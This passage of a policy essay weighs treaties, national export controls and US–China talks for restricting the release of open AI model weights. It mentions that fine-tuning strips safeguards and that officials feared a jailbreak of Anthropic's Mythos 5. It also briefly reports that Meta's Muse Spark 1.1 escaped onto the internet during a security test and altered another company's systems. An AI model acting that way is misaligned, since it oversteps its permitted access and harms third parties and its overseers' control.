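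That limit would stop a developer from turning an old public model into a much stronger one, but it would not stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards. Fine-tuning the hypothetical model on 10 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one three-thousandth of the agreement's threshold for monitoring.

The MIRI agreement's rules on hardware would have more effect on the use of public weights. They require anyone with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, to keep the hardware in a declared, monitored facility. At two bytes each, the invented model's parameters take up 5,000 gigabytes, so nobody could lawfully run the full version outside such a facility. Compressed to four bits each, they take up 1,250 gigabytes and just fit, leaving 30 gigabytes for the other memory the model needs to run. Most smaller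 open-weight models would fit easily.

Miotti's draft would go much further, because it bans possession and use without exempting systems that existed before the treaty. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is above the limit, so everyone who had downloaded it would have to delete it. Governments could enforce this against large companies but hardly against individuals, and even people using a harmless model would be breaking the law. A release treaty would do better to apply only to models published after a fixed date, and perhaps to ask platforms to take down earlier ones that fail a test.

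### Exemptions and staged access

Some models take a lot of compute to train but are not dangerous to the public. The MIRI agreement would let its technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above the training limit. A release treaty could exempt similar models if they are too specialised to help with weapons or hacking. Exempting institutions is more controversial. Several proposals would let one international laboratory develop models that nobody else may, but the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory.

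Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose replacing the choice between open and closed with several tiers. Most models would remain open to everybody. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved users. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights. If a model were too dangerous for any tier, its developer would not release it.

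The scheme is written as advice to developers, safety institutes and governments, but its tiers could become treaty clauses. They would address a common complaint that a ban would stop university researchers from studying powerful models directly. But a treaty would have to settle who counts as credentialed and whether an approved researcher in one country may get a model from another. States with no approved institutions might see the arrangement as a way of keeping the technology from them.

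Vetted downloads also differ from vetted access to medical data, because one leaked copy undoes the whole restriction. Suppose 200 institutions hold a model's weights, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of losing them to a thief or a careless employee. The probability that at least one copy leaks within a year is then 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are invented, but the risk rises with each additional institution, so downloads should probably go to very few of them. For a model whose release would be catastrophic, a sandbox is probably much safer. For a moderately risky model, delaying a leak by a year or two may be enough.

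### Who tests and who decides

Without a common tester, each company or country applies its own standard. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic judged in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

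The conditional treaty would give this job to national AI safety institutes, which would test models during development with access to the weights or other inner workings. Each institute may be able to test only its own country's models this closely, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. The most lenient institute could then decide for everybody, which is the problem Bostrom and colleagues identified. Scholefield and colleagues do not say how the institutes would settle a disagreement.

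The MIRI agreement deals with this by requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector to consent in writing before any training run in the supervised range. Applying the same rule to release would let the more cautious government decide. It would also let either government block a foreign company's product for commercial reasons while claiming to worry about safety. A panel of testers from several countries that published its reasons for each decision would make that harder.

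Drafters would have to decide what happens if the testers don't respond. In the earlier version of the MIRI team's draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a developer could start a supervised training run if the international agency had not responded within 30 days. That is tolerable for training because the agency could still order a pause. For release, a lack of response would have to count as refusal, and the treaty would then need a deadline and a right of appeal to protect developers from indefinite delay.

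The testing body would also need classified information that governments are reluctant to share. A biologist with access to intelligence reports knows which steps in making a weapon hold people back and can test for those. Özcan and colleagues suggest that safety institutes work with national security agencies to turn classified findings into guidance that other countries can use. They also point to the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the ban on chemical weapons.

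### Changing the limits

As algorithms improve, a compute threshold has to be lowered regularly to keep covering models with the same abilities. At the threefold yearly rate, those abilities need a third of the compute after one year and a twenty-seventh after three. Miotti proposes a conference in Geneva at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler would have officials revise thresholds every couple of months. The MIRI agreement has a review conference only every three years, but the head of its technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

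Acting quickly matters more for release than for training. Officials who discover that a training limit is too high can lower it and stop the projects under way, but lowering a release limit does not withdraw the models that developers have already published. This is a reason to start with a low release limit and raise it later, even though some harmless models would have to wait.

Most treaties are slow to amend, so the numbers would have to go into an annex or some other part that an agreed body can change without every country ratifying the change. States could also conclude a framework convention, a treaty that sets out aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The climate convention that took effect in 1994 worked this way. Governments might find it easier to agree that some models are too dangerous to publish than to agree on 10²⁴ or 10²⁵. But until a protocol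 set the number, companies could publish whatever their own governments allowed.

The treaty also needs conditions for loosening the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming AI development. The conditions for releasing model weights could be fairly concrete. For example, a model that finds flaws in banking software becomes safer to publish once banks have used a similar model to fix those flaws.

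Parties would also want permission to release their own models once someone outside the treaty had published an equally capable one, since their companies would otherwise lose users for no gain in safety. But a clause that lifted the restriction automatically would let any state outside the treaty cancel it, and a company could secretly help a foreign partner publish first. The testing body would at least have to confirm that the foreign model is equally capable.

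### Starting and leaving

Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. Two countries with no AI developers could meet that condition, so the treaty could take effect without restricting any major developer. Scholefield and colleagues consider the United States and China necessary for an effective agreement. A release treaty could require both, and perhaps France, to ratify before it takes effect. This would give each of them a veto, but without the requirement, the first country to ratify would restrain its own companies while their main rivals remained free to publish model weights.

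The months before the treaty took effect would be risky too. Developers who expected a ban might hurry to release models they would otherwise have kept back or tested for longer. The negotiating states could reduce this risk by agreeing to an immediate pause on releases above the proposed limit. Finke describes a similar problem at the end of a fixed-term treaty, when developers who expect it to lapse use the last months to prepare.

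Earlier treaties require very different notice periods for withdrawal, from 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention to a year in the Outer Space Treaty. Miotti proposes six months and the MIRI team twelve. Finke recommends only four, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke reasons that a member should be able to leave in time if a country outside the agreement suddenly starts building enough capacity to catch up. Among 86 agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had notice periods shorter than four months.

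Finke's calculation concerns a cap on training and does not carry over well to release. A company with a finished model has nothing left to build and could upload the weights within hours of its country leaving the treaty. The other members would need the notice period to prepare for whatever the company might publish, mainly by repairing software and strengthening other defences, which can easily take more than four months. A departing state could also let other members' testers examine its companies' unreleased models before it left, so they would know what to prepare for.

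Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not reliably keep states in. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states generally cannot leave a treaty that lacks such a clause unless all parties agree, or unless the treaty's nature or the parties' intentions imply a right to leave. In narrow circumstances, they can also cite an unforeseen fundamental change as grounds for leaving. Finke thinks an outsider overtaking the members might qualify. States also sometimes leave on disputed terms, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

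### Restricting release or restricting training

Even with all these clauses, a treaty on release would not restrict what governments do in secret. An intelligence agency could train a model of any size, keep the weights to itself and use the model to break into foreign computers without violating the treaty. The treaty would resemble the article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that forbids nuclear powers to hand their weapons to others but doesn't by itself require them to give up their own. Military planners might accept it more readily for that reason, but it would not reassure a country that mainly fears its rival's army.

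A working ban on training above a certain level makes a ban on release above the same level almost redundant, because nobody has new weights to publish. A release ban would still matter for three kinds of model. The first is closed models trained before the ban, which their developers could still release. The second is models that come from exempted projects, or from training below the limit that produced more ability than expected. The third is large models that somebody trains in secret, in violation of the ban, and then publishes. The MIRI agreement allows a pause in the second case and punishment in the third, but it has no clause that plainly forbids the owner of an old closed model from uploading it, though one added sentence would fix this.

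The conditional treaty needs a release clause more than the other two drafts do, because under it developers would go on training powerful models if they pass their audits. A model may well pass because its developer screens requests and watches for misuse. If the developer later publishes the weights, those protections disappear and the audit result no longer applies. The simplest remedy would be to require two approvals, one for offering the model as a hosted service and a stricter one for releasing its weights.

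## The case for national rules and export controls

Without a treaty, a government can pass a law requiring its own developers to get approval before publishing weights. It can also reach foreign developers indirectly, through the companies that store their models, rent out computers to run them, supply their chips or buy their services. Most people who favour this approach accept that one state cannot stop every release, but think national rules would still prevent much of the harm.

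### Where a government can step in

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at chokepoints, stages where a technology has to pass through a few parties. Advanced chips are one chokepoint, because few companies can make them and each one has to be shipped. Unpublished weights are another, because they sit on servers that the developer or a partner controls, but published weights are not. An essay in Just Security similarly predicts that export controls on open models will be "porous and ineffective".

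Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks national law could still achieve a lot after a model's weights are published. In Tech Policy Press, he argues that the United States should assess every highly capable model, open or closed, and ban those that fail. Somebody who wanted a banned model would normally download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law reaches all four companies. The model would move to the sort of site that sells stolen credit cards, and ordinary companies would avoid it.

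Critics reply that only law-abiding users would obey. MacCarthy answers that governments also ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography, even though criminals break those laws. The comparison with guns is weak, because a smuggler has to obtain each gun separately, while one copy of a model can supply everybody. Illegal images are a closer match because they are also files, and the law keeps them off most mainstream sites without eliminating them.

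Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model and a ban stops 95% of them. If each would have committed one fraud, the number of frauds falls from 1,000 to 50. Now suppose each is trying to make a biological weapon and has a 1% chance of success. Without the ban, at least one almost certainly succeeds. With it, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The numbers are invented, but a national ban works better against harms that grow with the number of users than against harms that a single user can cause.

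The model's size matters too, because most people who wanted to run K3.1 Pro would have to rent machines from a cloud company, which could refuse, while people could run a smaller model on their own laptops. MacCarthy also concedes that American law cannot easily reach data centres, AI companies and customers abroad, and says the remedy is international cooperation, particularly with China.

### Chips, distillation and testing

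In late July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic then published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposed such a ban and denied that the company had ever asked for one. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for permanent military superiority or repression. This danger does not depend on whether that government publishes the weights, because it might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army.

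Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will behave dangerously. He accepts that open-weight models may carry more of this risk, but points out that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning those businesses from using the models would not help.

This does not really contradict MacCarthy. Amodei objects to a ban on business use of only Chinese models, while MacCarthy wants to stop platforms and cloud companies from supplying any model that has failed a test, whatever its origin. Amodei also wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Amodei had written an essay that June endorsing a government power to block unsafe releases.

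The statement also recommends ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and acting against smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones. Chip controls would also make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law, including models that a developer might later publish.

Suppose chip controls leave a developer with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate the MIRI team cites, the developer will reach that ability about two years late. This delay is useful, but it affects harmless models as much as dangerous ones, and the controls do nothing about models already trained.

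Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the chip controls a failure because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, which have also had large loopholes. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and gets around the controls by renting chips through the cloud. The Commerce Department did not issue a rule on such remote access until 16 November 2026, according to a notice on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. China may also reduce the leverage that chip controls give Washington. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, to push demand towards domestic suppliers.

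Amodei's other measure is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which by the statement's estimate can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones. The place to stop it is the American developer's hosted service, where the company can look for suspicious accounts and the government can punish whoever runs them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* would leave complaints about distillation to the US International Trade Commission, which can bar imports that infringe intellectual property, but an exclusion order would not remove a distilled model from a Chinese platform.

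Mandatory testing is the measure most directly aimed at dangerous releases, and Amodei says it "would need to be global" to be effective, which means the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. So Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of national measures, thinks they are not enough to address the danger most relevant to release. He does not say in the statement whether the global rule should be a treaty.

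A national government can at least download foreign open-weight models and test them without anybody's permission. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) counts five reports on Chinese models by the Commerce Department's testing centre since January 2025. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Such tests can guide buyers and justify a ban on hosting. But if testers have to wait until the developer publishes the weights, their results come too late to prevent the release.

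### What the United States has done

The United States has used its strongest legal powers on closed models. On 13 January 2025, the Commerce Department created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published weights, in line with American export law's long-standing exclusion of public information. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful model to one customer in a restricted country, but not to publish its weights for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exemption left most open-source development outside the rule. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, so its effectiveness is unknown.

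On 2 June 2026, an executive order set up a voluntary 30-day review of new models' hacking abilities before release. Ten days later, Washington issued the directive that led Anthropic to turn off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way to get past the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. They say Washington had previously applied export controls to AI chips but never to a model.

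The directive did not last long. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 1 July, Graylin and Rosenwasser described the decision on Fable 5 as reversed. A 6 July trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the revocation of the order on Anthropic's models.

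The episode is good evidence that a government can stop access to a hosted model almost at once. It is also evidence that controls based on nationality are imprecise. In this case they cut off American customers along with foreign ones, and threatened to lock out many of the people who build the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad. The legal basis was also uncertain, since it is debatable whether letting somebody use a hosted model counts as exporting it.

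The next dispute was over Kimi K3, a model whose weights were about to become public. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. American officials accused Moonshot of illegally training K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "open source is not open season on American IP". Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, thought the dates made it likely that K3 had not been trained on Fable 5's outputs.

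According to Just Security, officials suggested declaring a national emergency and restricting transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, requiring companies to disclose their use of them, or having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters. Another proposal was to apply export controls to what American companies import. All these measures targeted American users, and none would have prevented Moonshot from publishing K3's weights in China. After an industry letter against broad restrictions, the government did not adopt a general ban.

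By August the government was reviewing the most capable models before release, under a programme that MacCarthy calls "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls. The review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the exclusion works as MacCarthy describes, version 1.2 would avoid the review that a closed model would face, even though Meta could not recall the weights once they were published.

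Few details of the programme are public. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Any compulsory version might face a constitutional challenge, and Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights.

The US government has not tried restricting the release of model weights, so there is little evidence from the American record about whether a national restriction would work. The 2025 rule exempted published weights, the June directive concerned hosted models, and the review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

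### China's draft export rules

China already had a catalogue of controlled technologies, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a list of banned exports and a much longer list of restricted ones. In June 2026, Chinese officials began discussing limits on advanced AI models with companies in closed meetings. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The talks covered both open and closed models. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials considered making leaks of proprietary model technology a national security offence.

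The draft that came out on 16 October was much milder towards open releases. In Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives the numerical tests for models and for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools.

| Technology | Test | Proposed treatment |
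|---|---|---|
| Models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Any size | Prohibited |
| Models offered as a service after training on China's "important data" | Any size | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or ability in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Planning by agents | Chains of at least 20 subtasks, divided up with at least 80% accuracy, with at least 90% of subtasks succeeding | Restricted |
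| Cooperation between agents | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent, with at least 85% consistency | Restricted |
| Use of tools by agents | At least 200 outside tools, with at least 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success in combining three or more | Restricted |
| High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Performance at the level of the restricted agents | Prohibited |

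Chinese data-security law has categories for "important" data and for more sensitive "core" data. Technology that meets any one of the three agent tests would be restricted. A separate agent test applies only when several conditions are all met, the first being a decision depth of at least 20 steps or a set level of concurrent operation. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI. It would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, the design of AI chips, and the fast connections that join those chips in large clusters.

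Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten. A top-ten test never becomes outdated, but a model can drop out of the top ten without becoming any less dangerous. The result also depends on the choice of ranking. K3.1 Pro ranked thirteenth on Agent Arena, so by that ranking it would have met the draft's test only because of its size.

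The draft treats several kinds of transaction as exports, including selling a technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad and letting a foreigner take over the company that owns it. 荣 connects the rules with Manus, an AI agent developed in China whose company moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and the company announced in August that it was independent again.

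Most ordinary ways of selling AI abroad fall outside the draft. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that it does not cover hosted access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, or lightweight versions that run on a user's device. Installing a restricted model on local machines abroad counts as an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the spokesperson says companies would receive more or less as soon as they applied.

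This has the same oddity as the American rule of 2025. Baidu would need a licence to install the closed ERNIE 5.0 on a foreign bank's servers, but it could get automatic approval to publish the weights for anyone to download. The prohibited list might be stricter, because a lawyer quoted in 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* says that companies can apply for licences only for restricted technologies. It is less clear how officials would treat a general-purpose model that is very good at writing malicious code.

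The ministries also plan to remove from the catalogue technologies that are no longer advanced, 央视新闻 reports in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). That makes sense for a country protecting a technical lead, but a treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation would have to tighten its limits over time.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026. The ministries do not seem to have issued a final catalogue by early December, so the licensing rules are not yet in force. Since 16 October, an interim rule has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies before making them, naming the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. Registration gives officials notice but is not a licence. According to 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October.

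### European duties and access to markets

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of binding law that covers powerful open-weight models. It spares open-source developers some paperwork unless their model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, have testers try to make the model misbehave, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties also apply to American and Chinese developers who put their models on the European market. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

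The Act lets a developer publish a model after doing its own assessment, without official approval. Some duties also fit open-weight models poorly. A developer cannot easily report incidents involving copies that strangers run in private, and if the Commission orders it to withdraw a model, it can delete its own upload but not the copies that others have downloaded. The compute threshold is also high enough to miss some well-known models. By the MIRI team's figures, gpt-oss-120b used about half the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

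The EU has influence over a laboratory in Beijing because of the size of its market, and MacCarthy wants the United States to use its own market in the same way. Every model, foreign or domestic, would have to follow American safety protocols before anyone could sell it there. MacCarthy thinks this would give China a reason to cooperate on safety, and that the US government gives up that incentive by leaving open models out of its review. China could hardly object on principle, because any developer, Chinese or foreign, must pass an assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a model to the public there, as Just Security points out. That assessment is mainly about political content, however. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 models that had completed the filing by the end of 2025.

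The strength of the incentive would depend on how Chinese developers make money. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes their strategy as giving the weights away and selling the products around them. If Moonshot were excluded from the American market, it would lose its paying customers there, but it earns nothing directly from free downloads. A company with most of its customers elsewhere might accept the loss. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the many American companies that use Chinese models, so a president might be reluctant to do it.

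### Whether restrictions push releases elsewhere

A common objection to national rules is that they only help foreign competitors. On 13 June 2026, the day after the directive on Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was a coincidence.

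They may be right about the advertising. But the directive cannot have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2, because nobody trains such a model overnight. At most it affected the date and the sales pitch. Coincidences are also quite likely when releases are frequent. If notable open-weight models came out at random, averaging one a week, the chance of at least one on any given day would be about 13%, and the chance of at least one within three days about 35%. Evidence that Z.ai had changed its schedule, such as an earlier plan to launch on a later date, would be much more convincing than the timing alone.

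Usage figures have a similar weakness. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and that in 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models. Most of that period came before the directive, and low prices could explain much of the rise. Measuring displacement would require data on how many of Anthropic's customers switched in June and how many returned after Commerce lifted the order.

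Whatever the reason for its date, GLM-5.2 still matters to the argument because RANE describes it as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. If that is accurate, denying foreigners access to Mythos 5 did little to keep that ability from them after 13 June, because they could download a model with nearly the same skill. A national control on one developer loses most of its safety value when a comparable model is public, even if the control causes no customers to switch.

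In China, by contrast, the draft catalogue and the interim registration did not stop open publication in their first weeks, as one would expect given the promise of automatic licences. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that Z.ai's next model was available to download, less than a week after the draft appeared. K3.1 Pro followed on 5 November, with more parameters than the draft's limit. These releases do not show how officials will use the final rules, and developers may even have hurried to publish before those rules arrived.

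## The case for talks and shared standards before a treaty

American law cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from uploading a model, and both Amodei and MacCarthy conclude that the United States will need China's cooperation. Many people who agree with them would start with talks instead of a treaty. Experts from both countries would compare how they test models and what they do when one causes harm. If that went well, the two governments could write shared standards and, much later, perhaps a binding agreement.

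### Exchanging practice without bargaining

In July 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published one of the most modest versions of this idea. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments' agencies to discuss a short list of dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The experts would explain to one another how they test for these dangers before a model's release and how they reduce them.

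The two sides would not trade concessions in the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander say the parties should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms". They accept that limits on release might come up eventually, but only after the talks have rebuilt some trust.

MacCarthy and Schonander take their framework from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls it "parallel" discussion and action. Each government adopts a safety measure because it thinks the measure is worthwhile in itself, and keeps the other informed. The precedent is from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By their account, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each already wanted the policy.

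Parallel action needs no inspectors, since a government has little reason to cheat on a measure it would take anyway. But it covers only measures that each government would take alone. Talks could add to those measures if one side learned from the other that it had underestimated a danger.

The model behind the unilateralist's curse gives a rough idea of how much sharing assessments could matter. Suppose two governments each judge whether an AI model is safe to publish, when its release would in fact be moderately harmful (*V* = −1). Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one allows the release is 29%. If they honestly share their estimates and both act on the average, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1/√2, or 0.71, and the chance of release falls to 8%, even though no rule binds either government.

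However, averaging does not remove an error that both sides share. If the two governments adopted the same test and it missed a dangerous skill, both would approve the model. Shared standards would therefore work better if each country also kept some tests of its own.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to go further and aim for agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest constraints on American capabilities. Unlike parallel action, such agreements could include measures that neither country would take alone. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn the talks into an arms-control negotiation. They also think the industry analyst Paul Triolo expects too much too soon in hoping for a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity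 and the theft of models.

McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that export controls should stay out of the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also rejects "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander would not offer China more powerful chips or access to Anthropic's Mythos to get it to restrain its open-source models. But governments usually want something for giving up an advantage, and without chips or Mythos, Washington would have much less to offer Beijing for restricting releases.

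### Whether open weights belong on the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander argue for keeping open-source policy out of the bargaining. They say Chinese companies publish almost all their models to build them into products and infrastructure at home and abroad. If American officials asked for restrictions, the Chinese government would suspect them of using safety as a pretext to hold back a competitor.

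The second reason is that the United States would be asking other countries to restrict the publication of weights, which it does not do itself. A government report of July 2024 recommended against such restrictions, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models for their "geostrategic value".

Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies China's AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same facts. In The Wire China in June 2026, they called open-weight models a "pragmatic starting point" for cooperation. Both governments want open models to flourish, and a disaster caused by one would probably turn the public in both countries against all of them. The benefits of open models also cross borders, so progress looks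 less like one country's gain at the other's expense. They add that outsiders can examine published weights without having to trust the developer.

China and the US have already started similar work separately. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank linked to the government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. The US Commerce Department's testing centre also examines Chinese open models. Loke and Casper propose combining these efforts in a technical working group of policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers. If it succeeded, the group could draft standards for high-risk open-weight models and later discuss red lines for closed models. They say this "need not begin with a formal treaty".

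The two proposals overlap. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome expert discussion of how to make open models safer, which they call an unsolved technical problem, but they object to pressing China to publish less. A working group could avoid that dispute for a while by studying technical questions, such as how well safeguards survive fine-tuning. The dispute would arise as soon as the group's standards implied that a developer should withhold a particular model.

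MacCarthy's own plan to bar models that fail a safety assessment from the American market shows how hard it is to keep the subjects apart. Although the ban would be American law rather than a demand made in the talks, Chinese officials who suspect a pretext in such demands would probably suspect one in the law too.

The group could discuss advance notice of releases early on. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service twelve days before it published the weights. The American order of June 2026 gives government testers 30 days with a model. If the two governments had agreed informally to give each other's testers 30 days with any frontier model before its weights came out, Moonshot would have had to wait about 18 days longer. It would have given away few secrets, because it was about to publish the weights anyway. The main danger is that the other government's hackers might use the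 model during those weeks to find flaws and exploit them.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who, according to the Carnegie Endowment, wanted U.S. export controls lifted. The conversation shifted to politics and trade.

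Interest revived after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. The company let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use the model to strengthen their defences, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

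Taken literally, Bessent's aim would require limits on release, because anyone can get a model whose weights are public. American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by such groups was on the agenda in Beijing, but neither government confirmed it.

In the next agreement, reached in Chengdu on 23 July, ministers from the 21 members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance". The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) notes that their joint statement also calls for respect for data protection and intellectual property. Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, called the statement APEC's first on AI to secure ministerial cooperation on open source. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the phrase about security gives hesitant governments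 a way to test and adopt open models.

The APEC statement, which the United States and China both signed, is the closest they have come to a common position on open models. But it sets no test that a model must pass, and it did little to settle their dispute over Kimi K3, which began the same month.

China and the United States held the first session of their new AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought such working-level contacts could keep problems from escalating.

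The governments even used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts in which the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

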